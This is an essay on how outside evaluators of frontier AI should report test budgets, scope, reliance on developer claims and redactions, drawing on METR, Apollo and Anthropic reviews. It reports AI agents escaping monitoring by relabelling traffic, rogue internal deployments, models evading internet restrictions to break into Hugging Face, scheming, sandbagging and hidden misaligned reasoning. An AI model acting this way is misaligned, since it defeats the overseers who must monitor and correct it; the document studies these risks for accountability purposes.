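One could object that none of this matters much, because no evaluator's budget will match a determined attacker's. A state that stole the weights could work on them for years. After a public release, thousands of people may look for jailbreaks and share what they find. Sixty hours from two virologists is very little by comparison. Evaluators also can't yet test at the scale some tasks require. AISI cites a software test by the research group Epoch in which a model used up to 1 billion tokens to make progress that earlier models could not.

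This is a good reason not to describe a score as the most a model can do, but it makes reporting the budget more important. A reader who knows the budget can compare it with that of the attacker they are worried about. Model M gained 6.7 points when its token limit doubled to 5 million. If that rate continued, an attacker with eight times the limit (three more doublings) would reach about 57 per cent instead of 37. This extrapolation is crude, and AISI is still developing ways to predict high-budget results from lower-budget runs, but a reader couldn't make even this estimate without the budget and the two scores.

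Many attackers also have fewer resources than the evaluator, and most criminals have no helpful-only model or virologist. OpenAI warns that testing safeguards with too large a budget can overstate the danger. An attestation should therefore state which attacker its budget is meant to represent, such as "a small group with $10,000 and one month", and report the score at both that budget and the highest one tested. It should also state the date of its prices, because as the cost per token falls, the small group may become able to afford a test budget that only a government could afford at the time.

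## How should the statement mark out what was and was not tested?

An evaluator should state both what it tested and what it left out. Sixty hours of work by two virologists can reveal a lot about Model M's knowledge of pathogens, but it doesn't show whether the model can break into a power company's network. Brundage and colleagues want every audit report to list the risks the auditor assessed, any it excluded, and the reasons for excluding them, such as limited resources, denied access or a risk that doesn't apply. The reasons help readers judge how much a gap matters. For example, if an evaluator skipped fine-tuning because customers can't fine-tune the model, the gap doesn't weaken a claim about customers' use of it.

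### Drawing the boundaries

An evaluator needs a threat model, meaning an account of who might cause harm, how, and with what help from the AI. "Biological weapons" is too vague a threat model, because a student following published methods and a state laboratory designing something new need very different help. The invented entries below describe a test of Model M's public app.

| Dimension | Tested | Left open |
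|---|---|---|
| Actor | One person with a biology degree and $10,000 | A state laboratory; the model acting on its own |
| Route to harm | Growing a known pathogen | New pathogens; chemical weapons; hacking |
| Capability | Fixing failed experiments, by text | Reading photographs; running laboratory equipment |
| Language | English | All others |
| Stage of development | Released checkpoint, M-0503 | Every earlier checkpoint |
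| Use | By the public | By the developer's own staff |
| Object | The app, with its safeguards | The weights alone; the company's practices |

Language is easy to forget. A classifier that its developer trained mostly on English text may let through the same request in Swahili.

An evaluator that takes its scope from the developer's safety policy will probably inherit the policy's gaps. Brundage and colleagues sort the risks into deliberate misuse, unintended AI behaviour, information security failures, and social harms such as emotional dependence. They found that company policies fully covered only information security.

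### True of a part, false of the whole

Brundage and colleagues call it an "abstraction error" to treat a finding about one component as if it settled the risk from the whole company. A flaw in Anthropic's monitoring shows how this can happen. In March 2026, a METR staff member spent three weeks attacking some of the systems that monitor the company's internal AI agents. Charnock and colleagues report that one monitor covered only traffic labelled as coming from Claude Code, so changing one setting to relabel an agent's traffic took it outside the monitoring entirely.

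Suppose, with invented numbers, that an evaluator plants 200 harmful actions in the traffic such a monitor receives, and the monitor flags 190. "The monitor catches 95 per cent of harmful actions" then describes the monitor fairly. But if only 60 per cent of the company's agent traffic reaches the monitor, and harmful actions are equally common in the rest, the company catches only 57 per cent of them (0.95 × 0.60). An agent that knew how to relabel its traffic could avoid the monitor altogether. Adding "in the traffic it receives" to the quoted sentence would keep readers from taking 95 per cent as the rate for the whole company.

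The same mistake can occur with models. A company's public app may behave safely while an internal version of the same model runs with far fewer restrictions. Apollo Research warns that internal systems may have permission to change code and run commands, and that staff may start using them before anyone has assessed them thoroughly. The mistake can also exaggerate a danger, since a model with alarming abilities may pose little risk to the public inside a product with strong controls.

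### METR's assessment of four companies

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assesses companies instead of individual models. It covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI between 16 February and 16 March 2026. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, along with private information about how it used and monitored AI.

In METR's threat model, the companies' own AI agents cause harm through a "rogue deployment", a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission. METR examined whether agents had the means, motive and opportunity to start one and to keep it going against security measures of varying strength.

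METR concluded that agents plausibly had all three for a small rogue deployment, but lacked the means to make one highly robust. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) specifies that agents could not have hidden a rogue deployment of significant scale from an active investigation by the company, or kept one going against a high-priority effort to shut it down. These conditions are part of the scope, because a company that isn't looking for a rogue deployment might not find one. Omitting them would turn the finding into a claim that agents couldn't sustain a rogue deployment at all, which METR did not make.

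METR chose to assess companies because it was studying misalignment, the risk that AI systems pursue goals their developers did not intend. A misaligned agent can do damage inside a company months before its release, and how much it does depends on the company's monitoring as well as on the model. Charnock and colleagues add that a model built only for internal use may never undergo the outside tests that a planned release triggers. METR therefore designed its assessment to be repeated periodically, regardless of when companies release models, and considers this much more promising for assessing misalignment than testing one model at launch.

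The wider scope left less detail about each company. Charnock and colleagues report that all four companies answered METR's questionnaire, but the three-week attack on monitoring systems took place only at Anthropic. METR also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies on capabilities or safety. Its headline conclusion therefore describes the four as a group, and readers can't use it to judge Google or Meta alone. The conclusion is about internal agents, so it doesn't cover customers who misuse a public product, and it doesn't cover models built after 16 March. METR expected rogue deployments to become substantially more robust within months. It also disclosed that it had not designed the pilot "to provide robust accountability", since, among other things, companies could leave without public notice.

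### What a test of the final checkpoint misses

In July 2026, OpenAI models got around restrictions on internet access during internal testing and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Apollo Research argued in September that testing the final checkpoint could not have caught this, because the problem arose much earlier in development. A misaligned model might also start a rogue deployment or try to poison its successor long before release. Apollo's chief executive, Marius Hobbhahn, went further, writing in a post that Axios quotes that "external deployment is just no longer the important barrier for harm."

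Training may also remove the evidence an evaluator needs. Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026) is about scheming, in which a model covertly pursues its own goals while hiding its intentions or abilities. Apollo argues that a scheming model escapes detection only if it both avoids blatant misbehaviour while its developers have effective oversight and reasons too obscurely for them to predict what it would do in other situations. An earlier checkpoint may not yet meet both conditions. Suppose a model's tendency to seek power rises halfway through training and then disappears from the test results. Training may have removed the tendency, or the model may have learned to hide it, and someone who sees only the final checkpoint can't tell which.

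A developer that notices alarming reasoning in its model might train the model on examples of nicer-looking reasoning. If it does this often enough, the reasoning may look better without the model being any safer. Apollo therefore wants outsiders to test intermediate checkpoints, inspect training data, and review how the developer responded to warning signs.

Apollo says it is very uncertain whether scheming is easier to detect during training, and it intends to do these assessments itself. The argument from internal use is stronger, because the Hugging Face break-in happened. But Hobbhahn's remark doesn't fit every threat. A criminal who wants help with a toxin usually has to wait for a public release, so the released version is the right one to test for that threat. Testing earlier checkpoints also helps only if the tests are good. Charnock and colleagues describe an Anthropic model, "Hacker-Opus",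 that was strongly inclined to take part in a simulated Hugging Face attack, although the company's automated alignment tests had not detected severe misalignment.

An evaluator who saw only the final checkpoint could write:

> We tested only the released checkpoint, M-0503, from 5 to 16 May 2026. The developer told us that its staff had used earlier versions since 2 March. We did not test those versions, inspect the training data or review how the developer responded to warning signs. Our result is not evidence about harm before release, and we cannot tell whether training removed an unwanted tendency or hid it.

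Apollo's pilot at OpenAI shows how to divide a broader claim into parts. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six people will spend four months studying whether models try to subvert the mechanisms that keep them or their successors under control. They will examine whether training encourages subversion, whether tests can elicit it, whether it occurs in internal use, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind it. Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) argues that a developer must be able to give a reassuring answer to all four questions. Testing a final checkpoint mainly addresses whether tests can elicit subversion and leaves most of the rest open.

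### Accounting for every test

An accurate report of one test can mislead if the evaluator ran others and left them out. Suppose Model M has a dangerous capability, and each of eight tests has a 30 per cent chance of missing it. If the tests are independent, the chance that at least one misses it is

1 − 0.7⁸ ≈ 0.94

so someone free to choose which result to publish would have a reassuring one 94 per cent of the time. The chance that all eight miss it is only about 1 in 15,000. Real tests often share weaknesses, which makes eight clean results less impressive than that, but a reader still needs to know whether the published test was the only one or the best of eight.

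Tests can also be missing from an attestation without any dishonesty. An evaluator may run out of time, or drop an inconclusive result to keep the report short. The attestation should therefore account for every test that the evaluator planned, ran, abandoned or left out, and record who chose each one.

| Test | Chosen by | What happened | Used in the conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 pathogen questions in English | Evaluator | Completed; 6 correct | Yes |
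| Virology quiz | Developer | Completed; 31 of 100 correct | Yes |
| Laboratory trial with 20 novices | Evaluator | Abandoned when the developer brought the release forward | No |
| The same 40 questions in Mandarin | Evaluator; added in the second week | Stopped after 10 questions; 4 correct | No |
| Chemistry questions | Evaluator | Planned but never run; no chemist available | No |

A careful reader would ask about the Mandarin test. Ten questions are too few to prove much, but 4 out of 10 is well above 6 out of 40, and an evaluator could easily have left out the unfinished test just to be tidy.

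It matters who chose the tests because a developer can steer an evaluator towards the ones its model does well on. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to set their own measures and criteria instead of merely checking the company's preferred approach. They warn that a narrow scope can let a company formally meet a commitment while leaving critical risks unexamined.

They also recommend pre-registration, in which scientists record their questions, measures and criteria for success before they know the results. A plan for weapons tests may be too hazardous to publish, but the evaluator could publish a salted commitment to it on the first day and open it later for a regulator, who could then check whether any planned test was left out. The evaluator should still be free to follow up unexpected results. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to be able to adjust the scope as they work, so the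 attestation should mark tests added later, as the Mandarin entry does.

The evaluator can't list tests it never heard about. Charnock and colleagues point out that developers who decide when reviews take place may be more willing to commission them when they expect good news. A developer could also hire three evaluators and publicise only the most favourable evaluation. The evaluator can partly remedy this by asking how many outside evaluations of the model the developer has commissioned, and printing the answer or the refusal to give one. The developer could still lie, but its false answer would be on the record.

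### Naming a test without giving it away

The statement should describe the tests in enough detail for an expert to judge their coverage, but not enough for anyone to reconstruct a question. For example, an evaluator could write, "We asked 40 short-answer questions about laboratory work with pathogens: 10 on planning, 18 on growing cultures and 12 on fixing failed experiments. None concerned obtaining materials." "We ran biology tests" would be too vague to help a reader, while naming the organism and the exact laboratory step could help an attacker.

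Similarly, METR's *Progress Report* lists, as part of the evidence for its findings on capabilities, six benchmarks, four of them METR's own, and eight open-ended challenges ranging "from hacking METR's infrastructure to determining how to mimic sunlight". This shows the number and variety of the challenges without explaining how to hack the infrastructure. An attestation would be better if it gave the subject of all eight.

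Sometimes even naming the subject of a test is hazardous. An evaluator with twelve secret threat scenarios could number them and report, "We tested scenarios 1 to 9. Scenarios 10 to 12 needed laboratory work that we could not do, and we consider scenario 11 one of the two most serious." The public would learn that the gap is important, and a regulator with the key could look up the untested scenarios. Exclusions need to be described as carefully as tests, because revealing that nobody has checked a particular route might help an attacker.

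### Where to put the main limits

A scope statement that includes all of this could run to several pages, and many readers will skip it. METR put the assessment dates and a statement on redactions above the executive summary of its risk report, where readers are likely to see them, but it used a footnote to disclose that the companies had the right to leave silently. One reader commented under the online version that this footnote might be the most important part of the report. When METR later summarised the findings for its supporters in the *Progress Report*, it kept the word "plausibly" but left out the terms on which the companies took part.

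The limits that matter most belong in the same sentence as the finding, because people quote findings without the paragraphs around them. A journalist could still cut the limits from that sentence, but would have to do so deliberately. For example, "Model M gives no meaningful help with biological weapons" could become "In English-language tests of its public app, with safeguards on, Model M gave no meaningful help with growing known pathogens."

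The evaluator can choose which limits to state with the finding by considering which gap in testing would most change a reader's decision. The untested languages may matter most to a company deciding whether to let its staff use the app, while a government worried about theft may care most that nobody tested the weights without their safeguards. The remaining exclusions can go in a table directly below the finding. General warnings such as "no evaluation can be exhaustive" should come last, if at all, because they apply to every attestation and readers who see them first may skip the specific limits.

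## What must be said when the evaluator relies on the developer's own material?

An evaluator rarely has time to test everything its conclusions depend on. If it writes that Model M was not sandbagging, it may be relying on the developer's statement that nothing in training taught the model to hide its abilities. That can be reasonable, but the developer has a stake in the answer, so readers need to know that the statement came from the developer.

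### Four grounds for a finding

An evaluator can base a finding on its own tests, on raw data from the developer that it has inspected, such as test transcripts, on what the developer told it in a report, questionnaire or conversation, or on an assumption that no one has confirmed. A developer's summary of its own data counts as something the developer told it, however detailed, because the evaluator can't see what the summary leaves out.

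A reliance statement should attach one of these grounds to each conclusion, as in this invented example.

| Finding about Model M | Ground | Detail | If it is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| It answered 11 of 30 pathogen questions | Tested | Evaluator's own runs, 14 to 29 April | The main result fails |
| It gave no useful help in the developer's red-teaming | Inspected | Evaluator read 300 of 4,000 transcripts, picked at random | Some attacks may have worked |
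| Training did not suppress its knowledge of biology | Told | Head of training, in writing, 22 April | Fine-tuning could bring out much more than the score suggests |
| The developer's staff have no stronger version | Assumed | Evaluator did not ask | The most dangerous model went untested |

A conclusion often requires several findings, and it is only as secure as the weakest of them. An evaluator that combines the first and third rows to conclude that Model M has little knowledge of pathogens is relying on the head of training, even though it ran the test itself.

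A single note can cover the whole document if everything in it rests on the same ground. Jurkovic and colleagues could use one because they worked only from Anthropic's internal risk report. Most evaluations rest on a mix of grounds. METR (2026) assessed in September how well Claude Mythos 5.1 could do AI research. It listed Anthropic's contributions (scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with a staff member) separately from its own small set of tests, and disclosed that the tests were not its primary evidence. Such a list shows how much came from the developer, but readers need a ground for each conclusion to tell which ones would hold without the developer's material.

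### Confirming, challenging and supplementing

How much reliance is acceptable depends on what the evaluator set out to do. *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members are AI developers, distinguishes three functions of outside assessment.

The first function is confirmation, in which an outsider checks whether the developer did its own assessment properly and whether the evidence supports its conclusions. The second, which the Forum calls "robustness", is when the outsider challenges the developer's safety claims with methods it chooses itself, including attacks on the safeguards. The third is supplementation, in which the outsider lends the developer expertise or staff, for example by designing a biology test that the developer could not have designed alone.

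Confirmation relies most on the developer's material, though how much depends on the method. An outsider can rerun the developer's tests, which may expose scoring errors or a result that depends on one particular prompt. This requires time, computing power, a nearly identical model and the exact original procedure. Reviewing the test design takes fewer resources, but the Frontier Model Forum concedes that a design review can't catch mistakes that appear only when someone runs the test. In a "holistic review", the outsider follows the developer's reasoning from evidence to conclusion. This can reveal gaps in the argument, but the documents describe how a safeguard should work, which may not be how it works in practice.

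"Outside experts assessed the model" could describe any of these functions, so an attestation should specify which one the experts performed. Supplementation needs the clearest label, because a virologist who helped write the developer's test has contributed to the developer's case and shouldn't appear to readers as an independent check on it.

### The GPT-5 assurance checklist

METR's evaluation of GPT-5 in August 2025 used METR's own tests, but its conclusion still depended on OpenAI's assurances. METR estimated that GPT-5 could succeed about half the time on software tasks that take a person 2 hours and 17 minutes. It concluded that neither GPT-5 nor modestly improved successors were likely to cause a catastrophe by automating AI research or surviving on their own outside human control.

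The measurement alone could not support that conclusion, because GPT-5 might have been hiding its abilities, or OpenAI might have had tools that made the model far more capable. METR therefore sent OpenAI an "assurance checklist". According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), OpenAI's answers made METR more confident that neither the measured capabilities nor the monitoring of the model's reasoning was misleading.

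Sato, who works at METR, confirmed that the published evaluation left out the checklist's specific language and some of its details. The checklist's topics are public, though. When METR evaluated a later OpenAI model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, in November 2025, it explained that this assessment and the earlier one both relied on OpenAI's assertions about expected capabilities, training pressures, elicitation, and the tools and permissions available to the model. It also published a summary of the assertions for the later model. The table pairs some of them with the likely effect of a false answer.

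| OpenAI's assurance | If it had been false |
|---|---|
| Nobody artificially suppressed relevant capabilities | The scores would understate what someone could restore by further training |
| Training put no direct pressure on the model to hide misaligned reasoning | Innocent-looking reasoning traces would be weak evidence against sandbagging |
| OpenAI had shared any tool or elicitation method known to improve performance drastically | OpenAI's staff might already be getting much better results than METR |
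| The measured capabilities fitted the trend in training compute | METR's six-month forecast might be too low |
| OpenAI knew of no evidence directly contradicting METR's core results | METR might have published a result that OpenAI had reason to reject |

A false answer would have left each model's measured task length unchanged but removed a reason to believe the model couldn't do much better.

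The second assurance shows that the meaning of a test result can depend on a developer's statement. METR examined 81 transcripts that included GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's reasoning and found no sign that the model had considered sandbagging. But the transcripts would also have shown no sign of it if training had taught the model to keep such thoughts out of its reasoning. METR also had evidence from outside OpenAI, including the poor reliability of earlier models on long tasks, so its conclusion did not rest on the assurances alone.

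METR said it had not verified OpenAI's statements and would "assume they are true for the purposes of this assessment". It had little time to check them, since OpenAI answered the most critical questions on 10 November and METR sent the company a draft report on 14 November. The forecast also depended on no major breakthrough occurring in the next six months, which OpenAI had not promised. A reliance statement would label that condition "assumed" and the answers in the table "told".

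### An answer that did not survive a follow-up question

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) shows why an evaluator should question such answers. Anthropic had argued that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed very little risk of contributing to a catastrophe through sabotage, and that this would also hold for certain future models. METR ran no new tests for the review. In the Forum's terms, this was confirmation by holistic review.

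METR read the unredacted report, a draft of Anthropic's internal review of it, sample data from the company's alignment tests, and the evidence Anthropic had used to conclude that Opus 4 was below one of its danger thresholds. It also questioned staff in writing and on calls. One set of questions was a checklist like OpenAI's. METR published the questions but couldn't publish the answers.

One question was whether training had pushed the model to make its reasoning look innocent. Anthropic first indicated that this pressure was negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated and found evidence that the pressure might not have been negligible. The initial statement resulted from a miscommunication inside Anthropic, which then revised parts of its report.

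The correction mattered because Anthropic had argued that Opus 4 could not reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks. METR thought the model might have learned never to put misaligned goals into words, especially under this kind of pressure. The disagreement slightly lowered METR's confidence in the report's conclusion, though METR still agreed that the risk was low. METR had only Anthropic's word for the corrected answer too, but a company has little reason to invent a fact that weakens its own case. Readers can therefore trust a developer's admissions more than its reassurances, and a reliance statement should distinguish the two.

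METR could not directly verify Anthropic's estimates of the "effective compute" that went into its models. Effective compute is the amount of computation it would take to reach the same performance with a fixed set of algorithms. The estimates were redacted from what readers saw, but METR considered them material to its assessment, unlike most of the redacted details, because they helped show that Opus 4 was not dramatically more capable than its predecessor.

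METR acknowledged when it announced the review that it had to assume Anthropic gave many of its answers in good faith, and that its practices would not hold up against a developer trying to game the process. An attestation that relies on good faith should include the same admission.

### Criticisms settled in private

By its March 2026 review of Claude Opus 4.6, METR was marking individual points where private information had changed its mind. In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk from the model's misaligned actions was "very low but not negligible". It had asked for clarification or more information on over two dozen points, and Anthropic's replies led it to drop three criticisms and downgrade a fourth from significant to minor.

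The downgraded criticism was about Anthropic's search for training exercises that might reward a model for seeking power. Anthropic told METR privately that its automated scan had failed on 4 per cent of the exercises, and that people had done a basic check of those. METR became less concerned, though it had inspected neither the scan nor the exercises. METR also wanted to know why Opus 4.6 was much more willing than earlier models to help with AI safety research. Anthropic explained, and METR withdrew its criticism without publishing the explanation.

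METR labelled the withdrawn items "Issue resolved by private correspondence", which is much better than deleting them. Readers can see that there was a doubt and that the developer's answer removed it, but they can't judge the answer. The label should therefore also include what resolved the issue, such as "Anthropic described the cause" or "Anthropic showed us the training records", because these would justify different amounts of confidence.

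Anthropic told METR that an experiment on hiding suspicious side tasks had methodological problems, and that the model's true performance was probably lower than reported. This made METR slightly less worried about that result, but slightly more inclined to expect undetected problems in Anthropic's other experiments. An evaluator who finds an error in the developer's material should report it even if the error exaggerated the danger, because readers rely on the same source for everything else.

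Anthropic revised its report in response to METR's comments, so METR wrote a second review with fewer criticisms. METR (2026) recommended that readers use the first review, which assessed the original report. The first review gives a better idea of how reliable the developer's work was before an outsider helped correct it.

### Agreeing with the conclusion but not the evidence

In its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (May 2026), METR agreed that there was very little risk of Opus 4.6 causing a catastrophe by automating scientific research, but found that Anthropic's evidence did not adequately support that conclusion. Most of Anthropic's autonomy tests had become too easy for the model, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff.

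The survey asked whether modest improvements to the surrounding tools could turn Opus 4.6 into a replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months. Anthropic reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold, but three had initially said such a replacement was likely and two that it was already possible. Anthropic contacted these five again and reported that they had either misunderstood the threshold or become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. One of the five never directly said that the model fell short, and METR objected that Anthropic had counted this missing response as a negative one.

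Even sixteen clear negatives would have shown little, because the lowest available answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". Someone who put the chance at 45 per cent would have had to tick the same box as someone who put it at zero. METR also doubted that staff could judge such things accurately. It reported that in its own 2025 trial, experienced programmers took 19 per cent longer on tasks when they could use AI tools, yet believed the tools had made them faster.

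METR saw the survey questions but only summaries of the follow-up conversations. It had no reason to think Anthropic had pressed respondents hard to change their answers, but it could not rule this out from summaries. A reliance statement would mark the questions as "inspected" and the follow-up conversations as "told".

METR based its agreement that the risk was very low on its own test results and on the fact that Opus 4.6 had been in public use for months without credible reports that it was automating any dangerous field of research. METR said it would probably have disagreed if it had had to rely only on Anthropic's original report. An attestation that recorded only METR's agreement would have misled readers about Anthropic's case. Evaluators should say separately whether they accept the conclusion and whether the developer's evidence establishes it.

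The appeal to public use holds only if somebody would have noticed and reported such automation. That is plausible for a popular product, but much less so for a model that only the developer's staff can use.

### Making reliance safer

Spot checks let the evaluator test some of the developer's claims. As with sampled transcripts, a random selection will probably catch a widespread error but can easily miss an isolated one. If one of 200 benchmark scores is wrong, an evaluator who reruns 20 has a 10 per cent chance of picking it, and that may be the score that matters. The evaluator should therefore also rerun results that are surprising, critical to safety or close to a threshold, which the Frontier Model Forum describes as the more common practice. Reruns mostly take computing power and staff time. A developer could still cheat by supplying a different copy of the model for the reruns, or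 by leaving its most worrying test off the list it gives the evaluator.

Raw logs let an evaluator recount results instead of accepting the developer's total. With the individual survey answers, METR could have spotted the missing response without Anthropic's explanation. Reading logs is slow, but software can narrow the search. In the GPT-5.1-Codex-Max evaluation, an automated monitor flagged 27 of 385 runs as possible cheating, and METR confirmed 14 of them by hand. Developers worry that sharing logs will reveal trade secrets. A dishonest developer could delete runs or hand over genuine logs from a weaker checkpoint, so the evaluator should ask how many runs took place and check that none are missing. Even genuine logs can be ambiguous. After its high-access assessment of Anthropic in October 2026, METR noted that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

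Signed representations are common in financial auditing, where managers confirm in writing that they have given the auditor all the relevant information. In an AI evaluation, the head of training might sign a statement that nobody had suppressed the model's knowledge of biology. Getting the statement takes the evaluator almost no effort, though the developer's lawyers may spend days narrowing the wording. A signature makes one person answerable for a claim that would otherwise come from "the company", and gives that person a reason to check it first. But it adds no evidence. Whoever gave Anthropic's "negligible" answer could have signed it sincerely. A developer could also choose a signatory who knows little, or add "to the best of my knowledge" to a statement that nobody has investigated.

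The attestation should print the question, the signatory's position and the date. The date matters because developers reuse answers. For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI gave METR updated answers to key claims from an earlier questionnaire, so a reader would want to know when the company last confirmed each one.

Staff interviews can expose a false answer, whether the company's official respondent gave it by mistake or on purpose. For the 2025 pilot review, METR arranged to interview employees who had not seen Anthropic's checklist answers. Anthropic asked for volunteers, and METR could contact them and other employees privately. By publication, METR had interviewed only one person, whose account had no substantial inconsistencies with the answers. If one in five of the relevant staff knew that an answer was false and would admit it, one interview would have a 20 per cent chance of exposing it, and ten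 interviews would have an 89 per cent chance. Interviews take up researchers' working hours, and a developer could coach the participants or divide the work so that few people see all of it. Employees may also be afraid to contradict their employer.

METR also asked Anthropic to let its employees read the checklist answers. This takes less work than interviewing them, and it gives anyone who knows an answer is wrong a chance to object, if they can do so safely. But employees who have read the answers can no longer give an independent account, so an evaluator should finish the interviews before the developer circulates the answers.

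## What must be said about the developer's power over the text?

An evaluator may not be free to publish what it found, even if it has checked every answer. Developers share private information under agreements, some of which let the developer read, cut or hold back the evaluator's report. An attestation therefore needs a redaction statement, in which the evaluator states what the developer could remove or change and whether it did.

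### From comment to silent exit

The mildest power a developer can have over the text is a right to comment on a draft. The evaluator still decides what to change, but the comments mostly favor the developer, since its staff will object far more readily to a sentence that is too harsh than to one that is too kind. Publishing the versions from before and after the comments lets readers see their effect. When METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's case on automated research in May, it released its original review, a version updated for changes it expected Anthropic to make, and an appendix on the differences.

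A developer's right to correct facts is usually harmless, because outsiders do get details of a company's systems wrong. But a developer can present a disagreement as a correction. For example, the developer may be able to correct the factual claim "The filter missed 12 attacks", but "The filter is weak" is the evaluator's judgment. The evaluator should have the final say on whether a statement is a fact or a judgment.

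Redaction can mislead even if every remaining sentence is true. Suppose an evaluator has three reasons to think Model M is safe and two reasons to doubt it, and the developer removes the two reasons for doubt from the text because they involve trade secrets. The conclusion hasn't changed, but the published case for it looks much stronger. Counting the redactions would not reveal this, so the evaluator also needs to state whether the removed evidence made it more or less worried.

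Delay can be reasonable when a developer needs time to fix a weakness described in the report, but it can also make a finding useless. METR's assessment of research acceleration at Anthropic came out on 5 November 2026, and Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, reported that the company planned to sell shares to the public later that month. A developer with the right to a month's delay could have kept such an assessment from investors until after the sale. An attestation should therefore give both the date the text was ready and the date it was published.

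A veto lets the developer stop publication, and readers can't detect its effect from the reviews that are published. If a developer commissions ten reviews and vetoes two of the three unfavourable ones, the public sees eight reviews, seven of them favourable. Each of the eight could truthfully include the sentence "The developer did not use its veto."

Letting developers withdraw silently has a similar effect on an assessment of several companies. Suppose ten developers join and two have a serious problem. If one of those two leaves without notice, the report covers nine developers, and the share with a serious problem falls from 20 to 11 per cent. The evaluator can prevent this by naming the participants before the assessment starts, so that anyone can see if one is missing. Announcing an evaluation of a single developer in advance would expose a veto in the same way, though some companies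 would then refuse to take part.

### METR's redaction statements

METR has worked under several different arrangements in 2026, and it has described them in more detail than most readers probably expect.

| Publication | Anthropic's or the participants' power | What METR reported |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier Risk Report, February to March | Approve, redact or anonymise their own private information; leave silently | Except where noted, no other redacted information was important to the conclusions |
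| Review of the Opus 4.6 sabotage report, March | Anthropic redacted its own report | Five redactions, with no large influence on METR's conclusions |
| Review of the misalignment section, 20 October | Veto the review or redact any part of it | No redactions; minor changes after feedback |
| Assessment of research acceleration, 5 November | Redact any non-public information | Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative |
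| Review of the automated R&D section, 5 November | Redact any non-public information | The review describes every redaction that mattered to its conclusions |

For the Frontier Risk Report, on rogue AI agents inside four companies, METR first wrote a private report for each company. Each company then approved which of its private information METR could disclose, and METR wrote the public report. No company had the right to approve the public report as a whole, whereas earlier arrangements had required METR to submit certain evaluation reports for approval. The companies received a courtesy draft a week before the planned publication date, and METR made minor edits for accuracy or to add information.

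METR mentioned a redaction only if it considered the missing information highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, a judgment it acknowledged was subjective. It did not note the removal of several interesting details that supported its main claims. It also set "a relatively high bar" for contesting redactions, because its work depends on good relationships with the companies. In some cases it left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. An evaluator should leave out claims it can't defend, but if it applies that standard only to unflattering ones, its report will favor the developer.

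The companies approved the information before METR wrote the public text, so disclosing redactions alone may not give readers all they need to know. An evaluator who knows that a fact cannot be published may never put it in a draft, leaving the developer nothing to cut. A statement that "the developer made no redactions" would then be accurate but misleading. A redaction statement should cover anything important that the evaluator learned but could not publish, whether or not it appeared in a draft.

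### Four criteria for judging a redaction

The review of the Opus 4.6 report concerned redactions of a different kind, since Anthropic had cut passages from its own report and METR had read the full version. METR assessed the cuts by four criteria, which it had also used in its 2025 pilot review:

- scope, meaning the general nature and extent of the redactions;
- justification, or whether METR agreed with the publicly stated reasons;
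- balance between the company's legitimate interests and society's interest in transparency;
- materiality, or whether any redaction mattered to METR's substantive disagreements with the report.

Anthropic labelled four of the five cuts as protecting intellectual property. METR found that one of the four contained no intellectual property, although it was commercially sensitive. The fifth cut was labelled "public safety reasons", and METR thought "public safety and operational security" would have been more appropriate. METR judged that disclosing any of the five passages would do Anthropic some harm and add little to the public's understanding of the risk, but that Anthropic could have released some of the information in one of them with little harm.

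These findings are useful because readers could not make them themselves. They can't tell, for example, whether a passage redacted as "intellectual property" actually contains any. But the materiality criterion covers only disagreements. An evaluator may also agree with a developer because of something the public can't see, as METR partly did in the pilot review when it relied on redacted estimates of computing power. For Opus 4.6, METR filled this gap by stating separately that the redacted material had little influence on its conclusions overall. Anyone who reuses the four criteria should also ask whether the evaluator's agreement depends on redacted material.

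METR also did not review whether Anthropic should have published the information it gave METR in private correspondence. Some of that information led METR to drop criticisms, so it may have mattered more to the review than the five redactions did.

The October review is the simplest case, since Anthropic held a veto but cut nothing. Jurkovic and colleagues agreed to the review before Anthropic announced new terms for evaluators, and they expected different terms to govern later work. Their redaction statement is good evidence that nobody altered their conclusions after they wrote them. It can't show whether a reviewer who knows about a veto writes more gently from the start, and probably no other wording could either.

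### What readers could not see in November

The assessment of 5 November was a much harder test of these arrangements. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks and held about fifteen interviews. They concluded that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at around twice its earlier rate, though 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them.

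Anthropic removed most of the best evidence, but METR had kept the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether any findings depended significantly on the missing information. It used that right to publish a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. According to Bot Mutiny, the withheld items were key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress (improvement from better methods rather than more computing power), and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR added that some redactions were hard to describe clearly without revealing the information Anthropic had asked it to remove.

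Readers can still check part of the reasoning. METR published its analysis of a combined benchmark score, which had been rising at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. METR also guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80 per cent of the current acceleration. This guess is much harder to check because, as Brinsa points out, readers can't see some of the evidence that METR used to weigh AI against other explanations. The redactions therefore probably weaken the second estimate more than the first, and a table linking each withheld item to the conclusions it supported would have let readers confirm this.

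Midway through the work, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between capabilities and safety. A list of redactions would not show this use of the developer's power, because METR had not yet reached a conclusion on the subject and there was no finding to redact. METR disclosed the change anyway. Dropping one question is a small version of silent exit, and readers won't learn of it unless the evaluator is free to mention it.

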